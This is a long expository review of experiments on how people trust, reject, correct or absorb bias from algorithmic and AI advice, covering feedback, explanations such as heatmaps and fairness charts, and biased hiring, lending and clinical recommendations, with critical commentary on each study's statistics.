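People who had seen the model perform still overestimated it, but by much less than people who had not. Although they knew the model better, they made a worse choice about whether to bet on it, because they remained far too optimistic about the human forecasts. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts thought, on average, that the model would be right more often than they would. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

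Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their confidence ratings support this. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had, while confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed. In a later experiment, however, people's expectations of the model and of themselves both fell by about half. Participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. People who had seen the model perform expected it to rank 15 perfectly, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected to rank 8. These expectations were still much too high, since the model actually ranked 6 perfectly and participants ranked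 2.

The airline task is also the stronger test of whether people reject a clearly better adviser, because participants' errors there were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among 1,036 participants, those who had seen the model err were clearly less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better. An earlier run with 410 participants found a difference in the same direction, but among those who had seen the model do better, it could have been chance (p = 0.11). In another experiment, seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, so vanity about their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

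None of this shows that people detect bias. The participants saw errors of varying size but were never asked whether the errors leaned in one direction. Errors for 15 students would also have been too few to reliably reveal a bias smaller than about 15 percentiles. The model was off by 23 percentiles on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 if the errors were roughly normal, and so a standard error of 7.5 for the average of 15 errors.

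Participants also had to use the model for all the paid forecasts or for none, so someone who had noticed a bias could not have corrected the forecasts for it. This matters because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### Returning to one that improves

People do not always abandon an algorithm permanently. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked participants to forecast river levels for a flood protection agency over ten rounds. In each round, the 87 people in the final sample made a forecast, saw the advice, revised their forecast and then learned the actual level. The advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm for 42 of them and from a human expert for the other 45, but both groups saw the same numbers. The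 first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. All the later advice was good.

The error did not reduce reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert. Over the following rounds, people's use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. The sample is small, and the screen displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could judge the adviser by more than their own experience. Still, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they had a reason to return to the advice, because the large error did not recur.

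Understanding the cause of an error may also help. The dot-guessers who followed the algorithm more closely on the pictures it judged well had also seen how it worked. But no comparison group received the same mixture of advice without the explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanation made a difference. Feedback can also leave people too trusting. Hanaki and colleagues' participants kept overpaying for poor forecasts.

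### When the right answer is only yes or no

Feedback can make decisions worse when each outcome is partly a matter of luck. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in March 2019 with 1,156 people who judged criminal defendants and 732 who judged loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people. For defendants, they estimated the probability that the person would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court; for borrowers, the probability of default. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, and their pay depended on a score for each answer:

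score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant fails to appear or gets into trouble, and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% therefore scores 0.51 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Some participants worked alone, some saw a statistical model's prediction, and some saw that prediction and then learned the outcome after each answer.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
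| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The same, plus feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

For defendants, feedback wiped out the whole benefit of the model. For loans, it wiped out about half. (Another group saw which facts had raised or lowered the model's prediction, and did no better than people who saw only the number.)

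Green and Chen found the likely reason in how people's answers changed after their first case. In the defendant task, 43% of first answers in the feedback group matched the model's prediction, but on average only 26% of later ones did. Answers moved towards the extremes, and predictions of exactly 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. Someone who predicts 30% and then learns that nothing happened may conclude that 0% would have been the right answer. That is true for that one case, but over many people with a true risk of 30%, answering 30% scores 0.79 on average, while answering 0% scores 0.70.

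Feedback showed participants how often each outcome occurred, but they also seem to have made poor use of this information. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, and 26% of the loans ended in default. A participant who answered 30% every time would have averaged 0.78 for defendants and 0.81 for loans, which is higher than every figure in the table for people, including those who had the model's help.

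People who received feedback were also no better at judging the model. Their ratings of its accuracy were not reliably related to how well it had done on the cases they saw. Green and Chen report that in the defendant task, these people relied on the model less when its prediction was better. The reliance test is harsh, though, because a prediction's score depends on an outcome that participants learned only after answering.

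Green and Chen also conclude that feedback widened racial disparities in how people used the model. Among participants who saw only the model's prediction, the average deviation from it was 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. With feedback, the difference was 4.1 points, because participants averaged 1.3 points above the model for black defendants and 2.8 below it for white ones. A second measure compared how strongly the model pulled people towards higher predictions for each race, and it showed the same disparity with and without feedback. Part of the increase on the first measure may come from the shift to extreme answers. Black defendants in the sample had a higher rate of violations (40%, compared with 21%), so pushing high estimates up and low ones down would widen the difference between black and white defendants even if participants ignored race.

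The study had no group that received feedback without the model, so it can't show whether people learned the wrong lesson about the model or only about how to answer.

### Learning from the advice itself

Another group in Green and Chen's study made each prediction alone, then saw the model's prediction and answered again. Even the predictions they made alone were better than those of people who never saw the model's predictions (0.772 compared with 0.750 for defendants). They were not told the outcomes, so they had apparently learned from the model's earlier predictions.

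If the advice is biased, people can learn the bias in the same way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but an initial group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad.

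New participants first did 150 rounds alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad, so they started without a bias. In the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted, from 50.7% sad in the first block of these rounds to 61.4% in the last.

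These people never learned the right answer. They repeatedly saw an AI's answer after giving their own, and treated it as if it were a correction. Glickman and Sharot point out that this can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. They also report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. Participants' bias did not grow when they saw answers that they knew came from other people.

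Vicente and Matute's participants also carried an AI's error into their own judgments, but they had practised a clear rule that they could have applied to each picture. People judging the faces had no rule that clear to check against.

### When the bias pays

Sometimes people see the results of their decisions accurately and promptly, but those results only measure their own gain. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) describes two market games with this kind of feedback. In one, 107 participants played firms that set a price between 10 and 100, and in each group of three the lowest price won the whole market. An algorithm recommended prices of around 55, far above the competitive level of 10. Participants saw all the prices and their own profit after each of the ten rounds. Anyone who followed the advice usually lost to a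 cheaper rival, and participants' prices moved steadily further from the recommendations.

In the other game, 129 participants chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, and the price fell as total output rose. At the competitive equilibrium with three firms, each produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 per round. If all three produced only 16.5 units, each would earn about 817 and customers would pay more. One version of the algorithm recommended producing 8.25 units less than a firm's best response to its rivals' previous output.

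| At the end of the game | Units produced | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 27.6 | 435 |
| Unbiased individual advice | 24.9 | 591 |
| Biased individual advice | 21.5 | 701 |

The biased advice kept output low to the end. The difference in output from the unbiased advice was only just significant, and the difference in profit was not significant on a two-sided test (p = 0.09). Even so, people kept following biased advice that made them richer, whereas in the price game they had drifted away from biased advice that lost them money, although they had detailed feedback in both games.

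We don't know whether participants noticed either bias. Rebholz and colleagues did not tell them whether the advice was biased, and afterwards asked about their trust in the algorithm and familiarity with generative AI, but not whether the recommendations seemed too high or too low. A participant in the production game might have understood that the advice favoured sellers and followed it for that reason.

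### Feedback outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, participants learned the result of every case within seconds. Green and Chen note that this would not be possible in practice for loans or pretrial release. The borrowers in their data had 36 or 60 months to repay, so a lender may wait years to find out whether a prediction was good, and by then may be using a different model.

Real outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a program puts the risk of default at 40% for people whose true risk is 30%. Each borrower either defaults or does not, and the observed default rate among 40 borrowers has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a ten-point bias could easily go unseen. A loan officer would need about 84 such cases for the bias to reach two standard errors. To show, by the same standard, that the program overstates the risk for one group by ten points more than for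 another, he would need about 170 cases in each group. He would also need to keep records, because he could not track that many outcomes from memory.

Seeing more cases does not help if feedback is one-sided, meaning that people learn the outcome only when the decision went one way. Green and Chen could use only defendants whom a court had released and loans that a lender had issued, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date and a refused applicant cannot default.

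Hiring works the same way. Suppose an algorithm assesses 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and 25 people in each group would do the job well. The firm hires exactly the 40 applicants that the algorithm recommends.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 30 | 10 |
| Good workers among them | 24 | 8 |
| Rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Good workers among them | 1 | 17 |

A year later, the firm knows the first two rows completely. Four in five of its new employees from each group are good, so the algorithm appears accurate and fair. The firm never learns that 17 of the 40 candidates it rejected from group B were good. It can see that the algorithm recommended fewer people from group B, but not whether that was justified. Its records would look the same if only one of those 40 had been good.

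The feedback the firm does get could even make matters worse. The firm sees the eight bad hires but none of the 18 good people it missed, so it may conclude that the algorithm is too lenient and raise the standard for everyone.

One kind of bias can be seen among the people hired. If the algorithm sets a higher standard for group B, the people it selects from that group will tend to be better workers than their colleagues. For example, all ten hires from group B might be good workers, compared with 24 of the 30 from group A. But a manager could conclude that the algorithm is especially good at choosing people from group B. The difference could also be due to chance. If six of the 40 hires were bad, all six would be from group A about 15% of the time by chance alone.

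To learn about the missing candidates, the firm would have to hire some of the people the algorithm rejected. If it hired ten at random from each group's rejected applicants, it could expect about four good workers from group B and at most one from group A. That difference would be a strong hint of bias, but the firm would have to employ around fifteen unsuitable people to find it.

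## Do explanations help people see the bias?

People who won't learn the right answer for years, if ever, might look at how the algorithm arrived at its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the dot-guessing experiment, an accurate explanation made people abandon the algorithm but did not bring their guesses closer to the truth. However, the experiment tested only one of several quite different kinds of explanation, and its task was unusual.

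### What can a reader check?

| What is explained | Example | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole method | "The program counts the dots in three boxes and scales up" | Whether the method makes sense | How far off this answer is |
| One recommendation | Coloured regions on an X-ray, or bars showing how much each fact counted | Whether the model used something irrelevant or forbidden | Whether it does the same in other cases |
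| The treatment of groups | "The model accepts 40% of women and 60% of men" | Which group does worse, and by how much | Whether the gap is justified, and which decisions to change |
| A chatbot's answer, in its own words | "I suggest this laptop because its battery lasts 15 hours" | The facts and steps in the text | Whether those reasons produced the answer, and what the chatbot left out |

The same model writes the chatbot's recommendation and the reasons for it. A shopper who looks up the battery life learns something about the laptop, but not why the chatbot recommended it.

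Studies of whether explanations improve decisions have produced contradictory results. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that being easy to understand or spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. Suppose a program claims that 391 is not a prime number. If it adds that 17 × 23 = 391, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute. If it adds that it examined the number's digits with a method trained on millions of examples, the user learns something about the program but still can't check the answer. Fok and Weld think that most decisions resemble the second case whatever the explanation. For example, nothing an algorithm could show a loan officer today would prove that a borrower will repay.

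Bias might be an exception. The loan officer can see that the model counted the applicant's gender against her, and object to that, even if she can't verify the prediction. This works only if the explanation looks different from the one an unbiased model would have given, and the loan officer recognises the difference and knows what to do about the decision.

### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an online survey experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The survey ran between April 2022 and January 2023, and the medical journal *JAMA* published the results in December 2023. Each clinician read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart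 failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with an AI model's ratings, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that 226 clinicians saw the ratings with an explanation and 231 saw them without one. The explanation was a heatmap, a layer of colour over the X-ray that marks the areas the model relied on most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, but the two groups add up to 457, the university's figure too.

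Some ratings came from models trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of old age, and not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought such explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them and stop relying on the model.

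| Share of correct diagnoses | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmap reduced that loss by 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If clinicians had used it to tell biased models from accurate ones, nearly all the benefit should have appeared with the biased models, but the heatmap helped almost as much with the accurate ones, adding 1.5 points.

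This result is worse than the dot experiment's because the clinicians had a good alternative to the algorithm. If they had ignored the biased model, they would still have been right roughly 73% of the time. Most of the loss in accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly cleared, because they accepted diagnoses that the model had wrongly proposed.

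Accuracy measures whether clinicians corrected for the bias, not whether they noticed it. Some may have seen that the heatmap highlighted an odd place and followed the rating anyway. A heatmap over the bones shows that the rating is uninformative, but not that it is wrong, since many 85-year-olds do have pneumonia. Many clinicians also lacked the knowledge they needed to interpret the heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. It would be useful to know whether the other third did better, because that would show how much a short lesson could achieve.

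Heatmaps seem to add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Yet in a survey also covered by the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for being understandable and trustworthy. So clinicians' approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it helps them.

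### When the model uses gender, and when it uses the college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) used an explanation that describes the bias in words, so readers didn't have to interpret a picture, as they do with a heatmap. The 350 American participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with a model's prediction on the screen. Most of the applicants' details came from real loans on the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added an invented gender or college to each applicant.

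The model used the applicant's gender directly for some participants and the applicant's college for the others. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, so college could act as a proxy, a fact that stands in for a protected trait. In both versions, the first round showed profiles of five men and five women, and the model predicted that three of the men but only two of the women would pay on time. Some participants also saw a bar for each fact, whose direction showed whether the fact had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. Nobody mentioned fairness until the round was over.

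| Effect of showing the bars | Model uses gender | Model uses college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women predicted to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men predicted to repay on time | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |

The bars revealed the open bias but not the hidden one, as one might expect. More surprisingly, they made people's decisions less equal in both cases, and equality fell more among people who had noticed the bias. Participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's.

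Participants' written comments suggest that they mistook the college model's bias for information about the colleges. Without the bars, they judged colleges by what they knew, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With the bars, they started to write that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Participants in the mock diagnosis task similarly picked up the AI's mistake about tissue samples. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI were less likely to see a problem with the college model, though not with the gender model.

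When gender was the biased fact, many people wrote that they had tried to ignore it, and those who mentioned it when judging a woman tended to predict that she would repay, or to stay neutral. The overall drop must therefore have come largely from people who didn't mention it. Ignoring one bar properly also takes some arithmetic. Suppose a woman's bars are +0.3 for the size of the loan, +0.2 for her occupation, −0.1 for her employment status, −0.1 for her state and −0.5 for her gender. They add up to −0.2, so the model predicts that she will pay late. Without gender they would add up to +0.3, and the prediction would flip. A participant who only counts bars sees three against her and two in her favour, or two on each side after crossing out gender. Goyal and colleagues found comments in which people agreed with the model because an applicant had more negatives than positives, although the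 positives would have outweighed the negatives without the biased fact.

Following the model also made people slightly more accurate. Goyal and colleagues had assigned the genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time, and they measured accuracy against those outcomes. The model treated men and women unequally, but its bias matched the repayment rates in the experiment, so a participant who cared only about predicting repayment had no reason to correct for it. This makes the experiment a different test from the X-ray one, where the bias produced wrong diagnoses.

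The experiment also had no unbiased model for comparison, so we don't know how many people would have complained about a bar labelled "gender" that made no difference to who got a loan. Such false alarms do seem to occur. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) in which explanations that highlighted protected traits lowered people's opinion of a model's fairness. The lower their opinion, the more often they overrode its advice, even when this made the outcome less fair.

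### Telling people about the gap

After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told all participants about the bias. They explained a rule of thumb from US anti-discrimination law, that the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's, and said the model had failed this test. Some participants whose model used the applicant's college also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

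Among people who had the explanation bars and the college model, the fairness rating fell by 0.43 points if they had only heard about the gap, and by 0.66 if they also knew which colleges were involved. They accepted more women, by 7 and 10 percentage points respectively, and about as many men as before. But the bars had lowered the acceptance of women in the first place, and the information roughly offset that effect. Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in how equal the decisions were between people who had received both the bars and the information and people who had received neither.

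Information without the bars did not significantly change people's decisions. Learning about both the gap and the colleges did raise the acceptance of women by 8 points among the 48 people without bars. The statistically significant rise of 7 points came from a group of 69, so the smaller group may have been too small for its rise to reach significance.

Several comments show why participants who knew about a bias didn't always correct for it. Some could not remember which colleges were for women. Others recognised the unfairness and still chose "neutral" or agreed that the woman would pay late. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

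In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed the gap between groups on screen beside an AI's recommendations, so that participants didn't have to remember it. Their 48 American participants, half black and half white, decided whether to grant parole. The criminal histories came from real records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness chart, in varying order. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which ethnic group, and how much each fact contributed. A short video explained how to read it.

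However, the AI's recommendations in this experiment were not biased. For every combination of race, sex and actual reoffending, the AI recommended parole as often as it advised against it, so it was right half the time. Daish and colleagues had filled the fairness charts with random numbers, so that half the charts showed a high bias and half a low one. The experiment can therefore show whether people understand a fairness chart and whether it makes their own decisions more even-handed, but not whether it protects them from biased advice.

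A modest majority of people understood the chart. On average, they correctly stated the amount of bias in 65% of their answers and its direction in 60%, though some of the correct answers were presumably guesses. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which is not a significant difference. But the 56.6% combines charts that reported a high bias with charts that reported a low one. If people trusted the AI less after seeing a high bias and more after seeing a low one, the two effects would cancel out.

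Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the size of the gap between the shares of black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which share was larger. They did the same for men and women. The average gap was smallest with the chart.

A gap measured in this way is never negative, so chance alone produces one on average, and it is larger when there are fewer decisions. A participant who tosses a coin for each candidate has no bias, but with only four black and four white candidates she will often deny parole to three of one group and one of the other. Her average gap can be calculated exactly for each number of decisions.

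| | Decisions | Coin-tosser's average gap | Actual gap, race | Actual gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| With AI | 16 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 11.7 |

The gap shrank almost exactly as much as it would have if the charts had had no effect and participants had just made more decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Real participants weren't choosing at random, but they were right only about 60% of the time in all three conditions, so chance played a large part in their decisions. Until someone repeats the experiment with equal numbers of decisions, it is not good evidence that fairness charts make people fairer.

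In both experiments, many people understood that there was a gap between groups when they were told about it plainly. Among Goyal and colleagues' participants, whose model did disadvantage women, those who had the bars accepted more women after hearing about the gap. Daish and colleagues' participants followed the AI about as often as before, but they had no real bias to correct. An experiment with both biased advice and an accurate chart of the bias would be more informative than either.

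### Reasons that nobody can check

An explanation may also raise people's trust without giving them any grounds for it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had 449 people run a lemonade stand in an online game. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make, and from the third day an adviser suggested a number. The quality of the advice was the same for all players, but its description varied. One group was told that it came from a human expert, and another that it came from an algorithm, with no further description. Three more groups were told that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. One of these was also told that it used the player's own previous sales and market demand, and another that it was 90% certain.

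The labels about data did not describe how the program produced its advice. On the days when the adviser did well, the program recommended the number of cups that customers were about to buy. Players could not check the claim about years of data, and it would have been the same for a biased adviser.

The explanations still had an effect. On the last day, players who had read one would pay an average of 1.8 game coins (worth two cents each) for further advice, compared with 1.0 for those who had read none. Explanations also reduced the drop in use after bad advice. On the seventh day, the algorithm recommended that everyone make ten cups, and nobody bought any. Use of the advice then fell by 41% among players with no explanation, but by only 16% among those who had read about the algorithm's use of sales and demand, and by 21% among those who had read about its certainty. The evidence for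 these two differences is fairly weak, because the p-values were just below 0.05 and there were many comparisons.

Staying with the adviser turned out to be sensible, because its advice was perfect again the next day. The claim of 90% certainty gave players a reason to stay, since it implied an occasional failure and roughly matched the adviser's record, whereas the sentence about sales and demand gave them no reason. Ben David and colleagues did not test a biased adviser, but that sentence would presumably have made players just as patient with one.

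A study that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations also make people trust bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so anything that made people more trusting would have made them more accurate.

Chatbots make the problem more pressing because they can produce a fluent reason for any answer, including a wrong one. A person's best protection is to check the claims in that reason. This works for a claim about a laptop's battery life, but an explanation such as "based on your preferences and current market conditions" is impossible to check.

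### Flaws that nobody suspects

Jabbour and colleagues knew what their model's flaw was and thought their heatmaps made it obvious. Outside an experiment, users don't know what flaw to look for, or whether there is one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image-recognition models. They added features to the training images that were correlated with the right answer but had nothing to do with it (spurious signals), and confirmed that the models had come to rely on them. Then they tried three kinds of explanation. One highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's answer, another measures how much a particular concept mattered, and the third lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

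None of the explanations was effective when the user did not already know which signal to look for. They did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This may be because highlighting the background shows that the model used it, but not that the blur mattered. Another possible reason is that someone has to think of blur before they can measure how much it matters as a concept.

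Adebayo and colleagues also found that the highlighting methods sometimes falsely indicated that a model depended on a spurious signal. A user who treated every odd highlight as proof of a flaw would therefore reject some sound models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations in the same situation, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective after all. Such a score measures what an explanation can reveal in principle. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps could reveal the bias in this sense, but the clinicians' accuracy barely improved.

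Inspecting a model sometimes reveals a flaw that nobody planted. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded facts. Closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was among its strong predictors of imminent death. Priests come when staff or relatives already expect the patient to die, so the model would mislead doctors in a hospital where visits followed a different pattern. This flaw was easier to recognise than a blurred background because the predictor had a name that anyone could read and find strange. The name of a women's college is also readable, but it looks strange only to someone who knows that the college is for women.

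Finding such a flaw is also usually a different job from taking the advice. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for medical AI, recommends looking at which facts most affect a model's output across all cases and combining this with measures of how it treats different groups. That would help with the college model, because the gap between men and women shows up in the totals even if nobody recognises the colleges. The checklist also suggests comparing the facts behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its errors. A clinician deciding about a single patient can't do either of these checks.

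## Do people notice when recommendations disadvantage a group?

A recruiter can only find out that a program is harsher on one group by comparing how it treats many members of each, and chance makes small comparisons unreliable. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 20% of the good applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the recruiter needs the following number of good applicants from each group:

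n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The two products are the variances of a single yes-or-no outcome in each group, and the denominator is the square of the gap. With half as many cases, the recruiter would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. If one in ten of the good applicants came from group B, she would need about 1,790 in total instead of 580. She would also have to know which rejections were mistakes, which firms rarely learn.

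### One person sees one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice only once has no other answers to compare with the one they get. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains answers that can be compared. Mahajan sent GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same request for financial advice on behalf of invented Indian people, changing only labels such as gender, caste, education and district. This produced 31,734 answers, one for each combination of labels. The model also estimated each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice.

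In the set without caste or district, the model assigned men 60.1% more in total at the start than otherwise identical women, and projected that they would have 46.8% more after taking its advice. It more often recommended cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy to women, and investing and starting a business to men. It also projected less for people from the officially recognised disadvantaged castes and tribes than for people in the general category.

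If a chatbot tells a woman to build up her savings, the advice is reasonable, and she can't tell that it would have told a man with the same job and education to invest. Asking again as a man would prove little, because chatbots often answer the same question differently each time. Mahajan found that paired answers for men and women had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared words, but this is hard to interpret because two answers to an identical request might also differ a good deal.

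The averages are stronger evidence, but some of the gap may reflect real differences in wealth. Mahajan considers the model's higher estimates for men plausible because they match patterns in Indian survey data. A guess that is right on average can still lead to worse advice for a particular woman. Mahajan reports that the gap after advice shrank to 7.9% when the request named a district, and attributes this to geography. However, the district set has only enough profiles to cover one age, while the other set ran from 18 to 70, and the model estimated that older people were much richer. The missing older profiles may explain part of the drop.

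Other models besides GPT-4o also have this problem. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested nine model versions on salary estimates, raises, counter-offers and prices for services in the Indian technology sector. The amounts differed by an average of 20.2% between requests that were identical except for a demographic label.

### Choosing candidates with a biased program

Recruiters see more cases than a person who asks a chatbot once, and many employers rely on them to review a program's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether this review removes racial bias. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, who believed they were seeing an AI's recommendations.

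For each decision, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was plainly unqualified. For the other four, the researchers used work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. They signalled race through names and memberships, such as an Asian student union. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates of one race and only one of the other.

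Participants made the first decision alone and the other three with recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, with one candidate from each race. Another had a moderate bias, which either followed the bias of real language models ranking CVs or reversed it. The third had a severe bias and always recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates, and the estimated probability that participants chose more white than non-white candidates.

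| Recommendations | High-status jobs, AI | High-status jobs, people | Low-status jobs, AI | Low-status jobs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |

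People who chose job candidates of each race about equally on their own adopted the AI's bias almost completely, whichever race it favoured. Their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations when the bias was moderate, but when it was severe, they favoured the other race in about 9 to 15% of cases. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson concludes that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless these were obvious.

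But people could have resisted the severe bias without noticing it. If 80% of people adopted the program's choice and the other 20% chose at random, 90% would favour white candidates when the program always did, which matches the table. Under the same assumption, 69% would favour white candidates when the bias was moderate and the jobs were high-status. That is somewhat less than the 75% observed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

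Participants also had little chance to notice the moderate bias. Each saw just one decision of that kind, and four candidates are too few to reveal a 74% preference. It was visible only in the combined results, which the researchers alone could see. Because the candidates were equally good, accepting the recommendation was also a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment is strong evidence that human review can leave a program's bias in place, but it is a weak test of whether people can detect bias when they have enough information.

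Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good and how important the recommendations were. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the program severely favoured the other candidates, so a low opinion of the advice evidently did not stop people from following it. Before choosing, some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace training. Stereotypes then seemed to influence their choices up to 13% less, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

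### When equal candidates get unequal scores

A bias is easier to see when equally qualified people appear side by side with different scores. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, presented applicants this way to 260 German speakers, most of whom had no experience in human resources. In each of two rounds, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, qualifications and a score from 0 to 100 for how well he suited the job. Participants could change the scores.

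Some participants saw a fair algorithm that gave nearly the same score to equally qualified applicants. The others saw one that scored the two applicants with Turkish names about ten points below equally qualified Germans and left them out of the final selection in both rounds. When the researchers later asked directly whether the decisions had been biased in favour of German or Turkish applicants, about 60% of those who saw the biased algorithm had not noticed the bias. Some of the remaining 40% may have guessed, since the researchers had mentioned this kind of bias in their questions.

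Participants corrected part of the handicap. Those with the biased algorithm changed the scores more overall, and they narrowed the gap between the German and Turkish applicants by about four points more than people with the fair algorithm did. That is less than half of the ten-point handicap. The changes varied widely between people, with some barely moving a score and others changing one by more than 50 points.

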